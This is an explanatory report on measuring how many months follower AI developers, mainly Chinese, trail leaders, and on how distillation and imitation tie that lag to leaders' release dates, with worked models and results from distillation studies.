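# How distillation and imitation tie a follower's AI capability to the leader's release dates

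## What does it mean to say that one AI developer is seven months behind another?

Analysts usually express the difference in capability between two developers' best AI models as a length of time. A developer that is "seven months behind" has a model today that is about as capable as the best one available seven months ago. The developer with the most capable models is the leader, and a developer that reaches similar capability later is a follower. In most published comparisons, the leaders are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) and the followers are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai), but the method works for any pair of developers.

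The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. From 2023 to the end of its data in December 2025, US developers built every model at the frontier, and Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), US policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Whether that comfort was justified depends on where the count of months begins.

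### The public frontier and the internal frontier

Nearly all lag measurements start from released models, because outsiders can test only models they can access. The public frontier is the best capability available in any released model at a given date. But developers have working models in house for some time before customers do, and they may never release some of them. The internal frontier is the best capability that any developer has in house at a given date, released or not, so it is always at least as high as the public frontier. The release delay is the time between a model becoming usable inside its developer and its public release.

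Developers seldom disclose release delays, but a few dates are public. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) cites one from the system card (the developer's report on a model's testing) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had access from 24 February 2026, and the company launched the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The February version may have differed from the one the card describes. OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, on 16 April 2025.

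A delay of a few weeks or months between finishing a model and releasing it matters a good deal when the lag is only a few months. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Their scores on a popular index were nearly equal, so the participant put the gap at under two months. Another replied that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at about six months. The six-month figure is a guess, but most of the disagreement is about which American model to compare with Kimi K2.6.

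The measured lag is the time between the public frontier reaching some level of capability and a follower's released model reaching it. The internal lag is counted from the earlier date when the internal frontier reached that level. Published figures are measured lags. Epoch AI says this is one reason its estimates may be too low, since leading closed developers "do not always release their most capable models".

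### Putting the models on one scale

Measuring the gap between two developers in months requires a common scale for their models. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) isn't enough, because Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then all score near the top, and their scores no longer show which is better. There may be hardly any benchmarks that are useful for comparing GPT-4 with a model from 2026.

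The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch's overview. It borrows from Item Response Theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A model that took only the new test can then go on the same scale as a model that took only the old one.

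Epoch AI fits three kinds of number at once: a capability $C_m$ for each model $m$, and a difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark $b$. The score it expects a model to get on a benchmark is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply near its difficulty but is of little use far above or below it, while WeirdML separates them weakly over a wider range.

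These definitions are circular, because a capable model is one that does well on hard benchmarks, and a hard benchmark is one on which capable models do badly. The fitting procedure handles this by estimating capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, computing power or nationality, so the index has no built-in assumption that later models or American models are better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach in detail. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the scale, funded that paper and provided some of its co-authors, though Epoch runs the index independently.

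The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, one point is a little under four weeks of progress.

### Counting the months

With every model on one scale, the lag is a matter of looking up dates. Take Kimi K2.6 again, with scores from Epoch's 2026 data:

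| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and was released on 20 April 2026. The public frontier first passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6's measured lag is five months. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model in the table, was already six points ahead of Kimi K2.6 by April, but the calculation doesn't use its score.

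In its US-China series, Epoch AI calculates the gap for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and counts back to the last day on which the best US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap grows by a day every day while China's best model stays the same, and drops when a better one comes out. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

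No Chinese model had passed o3 when that series ended, but one since has. In Epoch's 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, stands at 148.2 and o3 at 147.3. Both the measured lag and the internal lag can be calculated here because both starting dates are known. The measured lag, counted from o3's release in April 2025, was a little over nine months. The internal lag, counted from OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024, was 13 months, assuming that the announced model was about as good as the released one.

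The scores are less precise than their decimal places imply. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 in the data behind the seven-month figure and 146.5 in the 2026 data. The revised score is within a point of o3's, which Epoch counts as level, so using it would make the catch-up date eight weeks earlier.

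*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of an ECI point is a product of modelling assumptions, much as 15 points of IQ need not be the same increment of intelligence at every level. This makes it hard to say how much better one model is than another. It affects a lag less, because a lag depends mainly on the order of the models. Stretching the scale at one end would still leave Kimi K2.6 between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The spacing of the points still matters when an analyst uses a tolerance or draws a trend line.

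### Newer figures

In a more recent estimate for January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, with closed ones. The average gap was four months. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between Chinese and US models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed.

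The four-month figure comes from a much more lenient rule for when a follower has caught up, so it should not be read as a fall from seven months. Epoch refits the index on many resampled versions of its data and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The average gap was eight index points, which is almost seven months of frontier progress at 14 points a year. Epoch's earlier average for the gap between open and closed models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so if anything this gap had widened a little.

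Other measurements from 2026 mostly cover one or two models at a single point in time. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using its own scale and some non-public benchmarks. It too compared only publicly released models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 and a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. Seven months is still a fair round number for the average gap since 2023, but individual models fall well above or below it, partly because the benchmarks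 differ.

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap, in scaling01's terms, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two gaps would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady rate. They differ when the leader has just made a jump or when the follower is improving more slowly than the leader.

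Kimi K3's backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are far apart. Its backward-looking gap was about five months, because its score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already launched when Kimi K3 came out, with a score that scaling01 put at about 161 by converting from Anthropic's own version of the index. Kimi K3 scored far below that, so Mythos did not affect the backward-looking gap, but it greatly affected the forward-looking one. Extending the trend line of Chinese models, scaling01 projected that they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos launched, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, which are steeper, gave a little under nine months. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff first had the model, would add six weeks to each estimate.

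A forward-looking gap is a forecast, and the ones here assume that recent trends will continue. People prefer the backward-looking gap because it doesn't need that assumption, but it leaves out everything the leader has done since passing the follower's level. If the leader doubled its capability advantage overnight, the backward-looking gap would grow by only one day.

### Ability or copying speed

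How a follower reaches the leader's old level also matters. One way is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). A broader way is imitation, in which a follower adopts techniques that the leader has published or that outsiders can work out from its products. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique", while US developers who accuse Chinese companies of using it on their models call it "adversarial distillation". scaling01 thinks that at least some of the Chinese gains come from distillation but that nobody outside knows how much.

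A follower needs access to a model to collect its outputs, and outsiders normally get access only after release. Suppose two followers each release a model today that matches the public frontier of seven months ago. One got there through its own research and would have arrived on the same day even if the leader had kept everything to itself. The other started when the leader's model was released and spent seven months reproducing it. Epoch's method gives both the same lag, so a seven-month lag could reflect either what a follower can do by itself or how quickly it can copy what the leader has released.

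## What does a follower's lag measure if it learns only from released models?

If the leader keeps its models in house three months longer, a follower that learns only from released models starts and finishes three months later. Its measured lag stays the same, because the lag is also counted from the release. But the follower is now further behind the leader's unreleased models.

*America First*, an essay on whether the US could slow AI progress by itself, makes a similar argument informally. If Chinese progress follows public US models, Chinese developers would not necessarily take the lead when those models improved more slowly. US developers could also release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work much. This report's own derivation, below, works out how different kinds of follower would look to someone who sees only released models.

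### Two followers with the same measured lag

Let $L(t)$ be the capability of the leader's best internal model at time $t$, and suppose that it rises steadily. Let $h$ be the leader's release delay in months. The public frontier at any date is then the internal frontier of $h$ months earlier:

$$P(t) = L(t-h)$$

An anchored follower is one whose progress depends on what the leader has released. It needs some time to turn access to a released model into a comparable model of its own. This is the copying delay, $d$. The follower's capability today is therefore the public frontier of $d$ months ago:

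$$F(t) = P(t-d) = L(t-h-d)$$

Its measured lag is $d$ and its internal lag is $d+h$. The release delay has dropped out of the measured lag altogether.

An independent follower's progress depends only on its own compute, data and research. Suppose that it is $k$ months behind the internal frontier:

$$F(t) = L(t-k)$$

Here $L$ is only a point of comparison, because the follower would have improved in the same way if the leader had never existed. The follower's internal lag is $k$, which stays constant only while the two developers improve at the same pace. Its measured lag is $k-h$, because the public frontier is $h$ months out of date.

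For example, a leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it two months later, on 1 March. The anchored follower gets access that day, takes seven months to copy the model, and releases a match on 1 October. The independent follower does not use the leader's model, but its own research is nine months behind the leader's, so it also produces a match on 1 October. Both have a measured lag of seven months from the leader's release.

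Suppose the leader later lengthens its release delay to five months. It finishes another model on 1 January and releases it on 1 June. The anchored follower starts in June and releases its match on 1 January of the following year. The independent follower releases its match on 1 October, as before.

| Follower | Release delay (months) | Measured lag (months) | Internal lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
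| Anchored | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Anchored | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Independent | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Independent | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Judged by release dates, the independent follower appears to have gained three months on the leader, and the anchored follower appears to have kept pace. Measured against the leader's internal models, the independent follower has kept pace and the anchored follower has fallen three months further behind.

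### What the copying delay consists of

A follower can start collecting a released model's outputs almost immediately. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new release of Anthropic's Claude within a day of its launch, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by the US think tank SCSP.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a developer that knew immediately how to reproduce a new model would still need a training run of, say, three months. In practice, developers usually have to experiment first to find out what works. Epoch's example of the whole process is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

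Before the leader releases its model, a follower can do some of the work, such as training its basic text-predicting model. It can then use the leader's outputs only in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to give good answers. The copying delay covers only the steps that need the leader's model, so it can be shorter than the time needed to build a model from scratch. A lag of four or five months, like those of some recent Chinese models, is therefore compatible with anchoring.

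The copying delay also depends on compute. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Losing compute would lengthen an anchored follower's copying delay and slow an independent follower's research. The measured lag would grow in either case, so a wider gap after chip restrictions doesn't show which kind of follower Moonshot is.

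### Followers that are partly anchored

Most real followers probably do some research of their own and some copying. Pass-through, written $a$, is the share of a change in the leader's release delay that is added to the follower's internal lag. It is 1 for a fully anchored follower and 0 for an independent one. When the release delay rises by $\Delta$ months,

$$\text{change in internal lag} = a\Delta$$

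$$\text{change in measured lag} = -(1-a)\Delta$$

The second equation follows from the first because the internal lag always equals the measured lag plus the release delay. If the pass-through is one half, three extra months of delay raise the internal lag in the example from 9 months to 10.5 and cut the measured lag from 7 to 5.5.

In principle, an analyst could estimate pass-through from how the measured lag changes when the leader changes its release delay. If the delay rose by three months and the measured lag fell by one, the pass-through would be two thirds. But the data are noisy. The revision to DeepSeek-V3.2's score made an eight-week difference to when a Chinese model caught up with o3, and a change of that size in the measured lag would move this estimate by about 0.6. The analyst would often have to guess $\Delta$ too.

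*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes the closest published distinction to this one, dividing Chinese capabilities into homegrown and US-derived. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part includes distillation, help from US models, smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and purchased training environments (practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error). Only some of these depend on the leader's release dates. A smuggled chip, for example, is just as useful if the leader releases nothing for a year. A follower could therefore owe much of its capability to the US and still have a low pass-through.

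*America First* asks what proportion of a non-US developer's release is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models", which sounds closer to pass-through. But even an exact answer could be misleading, because it doesn't measure how much later the follower would have arrived without the leader's release. Suppose that a follower does 90% of the work itself but cannot finish without the leader's outputs. Its pass-through is 1, because each month of waiting delays the finished model by a month. Another follower might take 90% of its training examples from the leader's model but be able to buy equally good ones elsewhere within a week, so its pass-through is close to 0.

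Pass-through can also change with the length of the release delay. Suppose a follower can copy a model seven months after its release, or match it through its own research 12 months after the leader builds it. If the leader waits two months to release the model, copying puts the follower nine months behind, so it copies. With a five-month delay, the two routes take equally long. With an eight-month delay, copying would take 15 months, so the follower does its own research and stays 12 months behind. Pass-through is therefore 1 as the delay rises from two months to five, and 0 as it rises from five to eight. A forecast based only on the shorter delays would treat this follower as fully anchored to release dates and overestimate how much a long delay would slow it.

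### When would the difference become visible?

The lags in the worked example apply once everyone has adjusted to the new release delay. Before then, the two followers are indistinguishable for several months, because the anchored follower keeps improving at its old pace until it has worked through its backlog of released models.

When the leader lengthens its release delay from two months to five, it releases nothing new for three months, because it holds back the models due out in that period. Both followers continue to improve, and their gap to the public frontier narrows. After seven months the anchored follower reaches the pause in releases and stalls for three months, while the independent follower keeps improving.

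The two followers differ more sharply if the leader stops releasing models but keeps improving them internally. Both catch up with the public frontier over the first seven months. The anchored follower then stalls there because it has nothing better to copy, while the independent follower moves past it.

The table gives the followers' distance from the public frontier in ECI points, assuming that the leader improves by 14 points a year.

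| Months after the change | Longer delay: anchored | Longer delay: independent | No more releases: anchored | No more releases: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 behind | 8.2 behind | 8.2 behind | 8.2 behind |
| 3 | 4.7 behind | 4.7 behind | 4.7 behind | 4.7 behind |
| 7 | 4.7 behind | 4.7 behind | level | level |
| 10 | 8.2 behind | 4.7 behind | level | 3.5 ahead |

The gap nearly halves by the third month in every column. A narrowing gap is therefore not evidence that a follower is independent, at least until the copying delay has passed. SCSP also warns that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. This matters for interpreting 2026, when leaders held back some of their best models and scaling01 suspected that this explained Kimi K3's apparent catch-up.

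The lag in months responds even more slowly than the gap in points. By Epoch's method of counting back, both followers would stay seven months behind for the first seven months after the delay lengthened, because they would still be passing levels that the public frontier had reached under the old delay. Both lags would then drop to four months, but the anchored follower's would climb back to seven over the next three months. An analyst who checked in the eighth month could easily conclude that both had caught up permanently.

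If releases stop, the two followers' lags behind the leader's internal models also diverge. A year after the last release, the independent follower is still nine months behind. The anchored follower is 14 months behind, and its lag grows by a month every month, although it matches the best publicly available model.

Stalling and overtaking are therefore better evidence than a narrowing gap, but developers release models at intervals. One that releases a major model every six months will seem to have stalled for most of the year in any case. To identify a real stall, an analyst would need to see at least one new release fail to pass the public frontier after that frontier had stopped moving.

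### What could break the model?

Several leaders compete, and the first to release a model at a given level sets the anchor for that level. Suppose one leader finishes a model in January and holds it until June, while a rival reaches the same level in March and releases its model in April. An anchored follower can start copying in April, so the first leader's continued wait until June does not delay it. The relevant release delay is the time from the first internal model at that level to the first public one, which here is three months. An anchored follower may therefore hardly respond when one leader holds a model back, but respond fully when all of them do.

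Followers can also copy each other. The US think tank CNAS (2026) argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains from a US model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from that developer's models. A company that had never queried a US model could then be fully anchored to US releases. It would look independent, but a pause in US releases would still slow its progress, though later than for the first developer because the gains reach it second-hand.

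Leaks have the opposite effect. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers and moves between companies as ways knowledge spreads, and both can happen before a release. If a follower learns how a model works $e$ months after the leader has it in house, and then needs $d$ months to build its own, its internal lag is $e+d$ whatever the release delay. This follower behaves exactly like an independent one with $k=e+d$. It could overtake a stationary public frontier while relying entirely on the leader's ideas, so overtaking would show only that a follower doesn't need the leader's releases.

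A follower may be anchored for some skills and independent for others. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". They can be very large for skills the follower has no full process for training, and small for others. Release delays can also differ by skill. scaling01 notes that US developers put safety filters on their models' answers about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. Followers can't distil those skills unless they find a way around the filters, so for those skills the models are effectively unreleased. An overall index such as the ECI averages across skills, so a follower with an overall pass-through of one half might not have that pass-through for any single skill.

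The follower has unreleased models too. The equations measure the time until its model is public, so $d$ or $k$ includes its own release delay. A follower that finished a model in five months and held it for two would have the same measured lag as one that took seven months and released immediately. A change in the follower's release policy would also look like a change in its ability. If it began to keep its best models private, analysts would see its progress appear to stall and might attribute this to a lack of new US models to copy.

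Then there is the assumption that copying brings the student exactly level with its teacher. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse competition between an established company and a rival that distils from it. They assume that a model trained solely by distillation never quite matches its teacher, since distillation creates no information that the teacher didn't already have. In their model, the student's quality after training on $n$ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) is

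$$g(n) = q_{\max} - \frac{k_d}{n^{t}}$$

where $k_d$ reflects how efficiently the student learns, and $t$, which here is a learning rate between 0 and 1, governs how quickly extra data stops helping. More tokens always improve the student, but by less and less, and its ceiling $q_{\max}$ is below the teacher's quality. Their model has a single teacher and no release dates, so it has no equivalent of $h$ or $d$. Applied here, their ceiling would make an anchored follower stall slightly below a stationary public frontier. While releases continued, the follower would need the leader's next, better model before it could match the current one, which would add the interval between the two releases to its measured lag.

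Student models do sometimes surpass their teachers, however, particularly if they get further training of their own. An anchored follower with this advantage would move slightly ahead of the best public models if no better ones were released, and then stop improving. A lead of a point or two would therefore be weak evidence that the follower is independent. Continued improvement over several of its own releases, with nothing new to copy, would be much stronger evidence.

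### Copying in growth economics

Economists have long used models of leaders and followers to explain why poorer countries can grow faster than rich ones. In the model in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997), discoveries in the leading economies drive growth everywhere in the long run. Follower economies catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range".

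The range is limited because copying becomes more expensive as a country catches up. A country that is far behind can start with the easy ones from a large stock of foreign ideas. As it catches up, fewer uncopied ideas remain, and they are harder to copy. Connolly builds on this work in *Technological Diffusion through Trade and Imitation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, and describes the cost of imitation in the model as rising with the ratio of the follower's technology to the leader's. The follower's growth therefore slows as it approaches the leader, until both grow at the same rate.

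This model would predict a stable lag for AI developers that mostly copy. The follower's researchers can be less productive than the leader's, as long as copying is easy enough at the follower's usual distance for it to keep up with the flow of new ideas. scaling01 includes a simple version of this among the possible reasons for rapid Chinese progress, suggesting that catching up is easier because followers can see from the frontier which direction to take.

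Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model has no release delay, and its followers can pay to copy any idea the leader has had. With a delay, they could copy only ideas that were already public. If the leader then stopped releasing, the stock of uncopied ideas would shrink and each one would cost more to copy. The anchored follower in the table improves at full speed for seven months and then stops. With rising costs, it would slow down as it neared the public frontier. If it closed half of the remaining gap every three months, a gap of eight points would shrink to four, then two, then one. An independent follower would cover the same distance at a steady pace. A slowdown well short of the public frontier could therefore be an earlier sign of anchoring than a stall, though a shortage of compute could also cause a slowdown.

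The stall might not be permanent either. Once copying costs more than inventing, a follower with a research staff has a reason to invent. It would then move past the public frontier at the speed of its own research, which might be slow. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, and doubts that smaller developers can out-invent the large ones.

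The leader's progress may also depend partly on its followers, which the equations above leave out by treating $L(t)$ as given. Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude from their growth model that where intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. If copying takes enough of a leader's revenue, the leader may invest less and its internal frontier may rise more slowly. Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, who can read and reuse what open developers publish.

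Connolly adds that copying can teach a follower to invent, because firms that take products apart learn how to improve them. In Connolly's model, past imitation makes later innovation easier, although past innovation helps more, and a follower that starts by imitating can overtake the leader. If AI developers learn in the same way, their pass-through will fall as they gain experience, and an estimate from one pause in releases will be too high for the next.

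## How does training on another model's outputs transfer its abilities?

The copying delay depends on how much a follower can learn from a released model's outputs, and how fast. Researchers developed distillation to transfer a large model's abilities to one that was cheaper to run, within a single organisation. They owned both models and could read any number from the larger one. A follower copying a rival's model usually gets only text, which carries less information but is often enough to transfer the model's abilities.

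### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the standard method. A model that classifies pictures gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a model shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", though still many times more than it gives to "carrot". These small numbers contain a lot of information about which things the teacher treats as similar, which a student that sees only the label "BMW" misses.

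Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues first made them larger. If $v_i$ is the teacher's raw score for label $i$, its probability for that label is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 10 for the BMW, 4 for the truck and 0 for the carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the student can now learn from all three.

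The student calculates its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training adjusts it to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\,w\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; (1-w)\log q^{*}$$

where $q^{*}$ is the probability that the student gives to the correct label at a temperature of 1. The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards the right answer, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving it much less weight. The factor $T^2$ is there because a higher temperature weakens the first term's influence on training.

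"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the smaller network saw no 3s during distillation. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction (tuned on the test images) for how rarely it guessed 3. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

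A language model makes the same kind of choice for every token it writes, with its whole vocabulary as the labels. Most commercial interfaces return the chosen tokens but not the probabilities, so the original method can't be used through them, as Interconnects points out.

### Working from text alone

A follower can still collect the text and train its student to predict it. If the teacher answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

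$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Averaged over a very large number of the teacher's answers, training on them is the same as matching the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. But a single answer shows only the tokens the teacher produced, not how likely the alternatives were, so the follower needs more examples to get the same information. Interconnects prefers to call this training on synthetic data, though the looser use of "distillation" remains common.

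CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several uses for a teacher's outputs besides imitating its answers. The follower can ask for reasoning traces as well as answers, have the teacher write new tasks and scenarios for the student to practise on, or have it clean the student's training data by finding duplicates, errors and junk. In the view of Interconnects, most distillation is mundane processing of this last kind, which uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

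The teacher can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem and gets a reward that depends on how well it did. According to CNAS, a simple program can grade arithmetic, but only a very capable model could grade the conversion of an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature kept. The student learns which of its own attempts the teacher would prefer, without having to copy the teacher's wording.

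Imitation and reinforcement learning also work well in sequence, for a reason visible in the formula that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training then makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. A student that has already imitated good solutions will succeed at least occasionally on harder questions, so more of those questions become useful for training.

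### Why the first attempts disappointed

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they had nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. Imitation at first seemed to work, as crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

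Imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 20 to 15, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. More imitation data did not help. The students had picked up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did the same only 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the best-trained student. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The students' confident, tidy answers apparently fooled raters who didn't check the facts.

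Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten factual questions with their answers and had it write 6,000 more in the same style. Training on these questions and answers raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, nearly two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's score. They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that a little fine-tuning mainly helps it use the knowledge it already has. They advised open developers to build better base models.

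Followers have since done so, and they now train on long worked solutions instead of chat logs, often for problems with answers that a program can check. A method for solving equations is easier to learn from examples than thousands of unrelated facts are, so Gudibande and colleagues' result was never a good guide to how well reasoning would transfer.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models

In the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek used its own model, R1, as the teacher. It released R1 in January 2025 together with several smaller students, including four built from Alibaba's open Qwen models. DeepSeek trained the students on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, mainly in maths and code, with full reasoning traces, and DeepSeek kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. The examples averaged nearly 5,400 tokens each and totalled 4.3 billion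 tokens, almost 30 times as many as in Gudibande and colleagues' largest run. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the students themselves.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH-500 has easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
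|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science, and another only on R1's examples. The model trained on examples scored higher on every test, by 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models of its own, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but got no meaningful improvement on AIME because their longer answers became repetitive. Small models evidently have trouble developing long chains of reasoning through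 reinforcement learning but can learn to produce them from examples.

The gains were uneven. The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but did little better than guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question. The students also differ in more than size, since the 1.5B and 7B ones started from Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised for maths, which probably raised their maths scores.

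### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning traces, but many commercial developers now hide their models' traces or show only summaries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student model can learn from different kinds of output. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

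On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on only the questions and correct answers. After training on traces from the commercial models, it scored between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. Summaries helped less than full traces but still produced a real improvement, and final answers alone generally helped least.

The jump on GSM8K probably exaggerates how much ability the traces transferred. A score below 1% suggests that the untrained student often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Training may have partly taught it to write out its working before answering, using arithmetic it could already do. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored 12% to 16% after training on the traces, against 11% after training on questions and answers alone, and the traces from one of the three teachers added less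 than a point.

Developers can also alter a model's outputs to make them less useful for training. One such defence steers the teacher away from the wording that would help a student most. When Allouah and colleagues applied it to an open teacher, a student's GSM8K score fell from 57% to 34%, and the teacher's own score fell by five points. They then trained the student on the same outputs but weighted each example in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ estimates how much training on the example would improve the student's results on a separate set of problems, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weighting favours the most useful examples. The student's score rose to 52%, so most of the defence's apparent effect had depended on the student weighting all examples equally.

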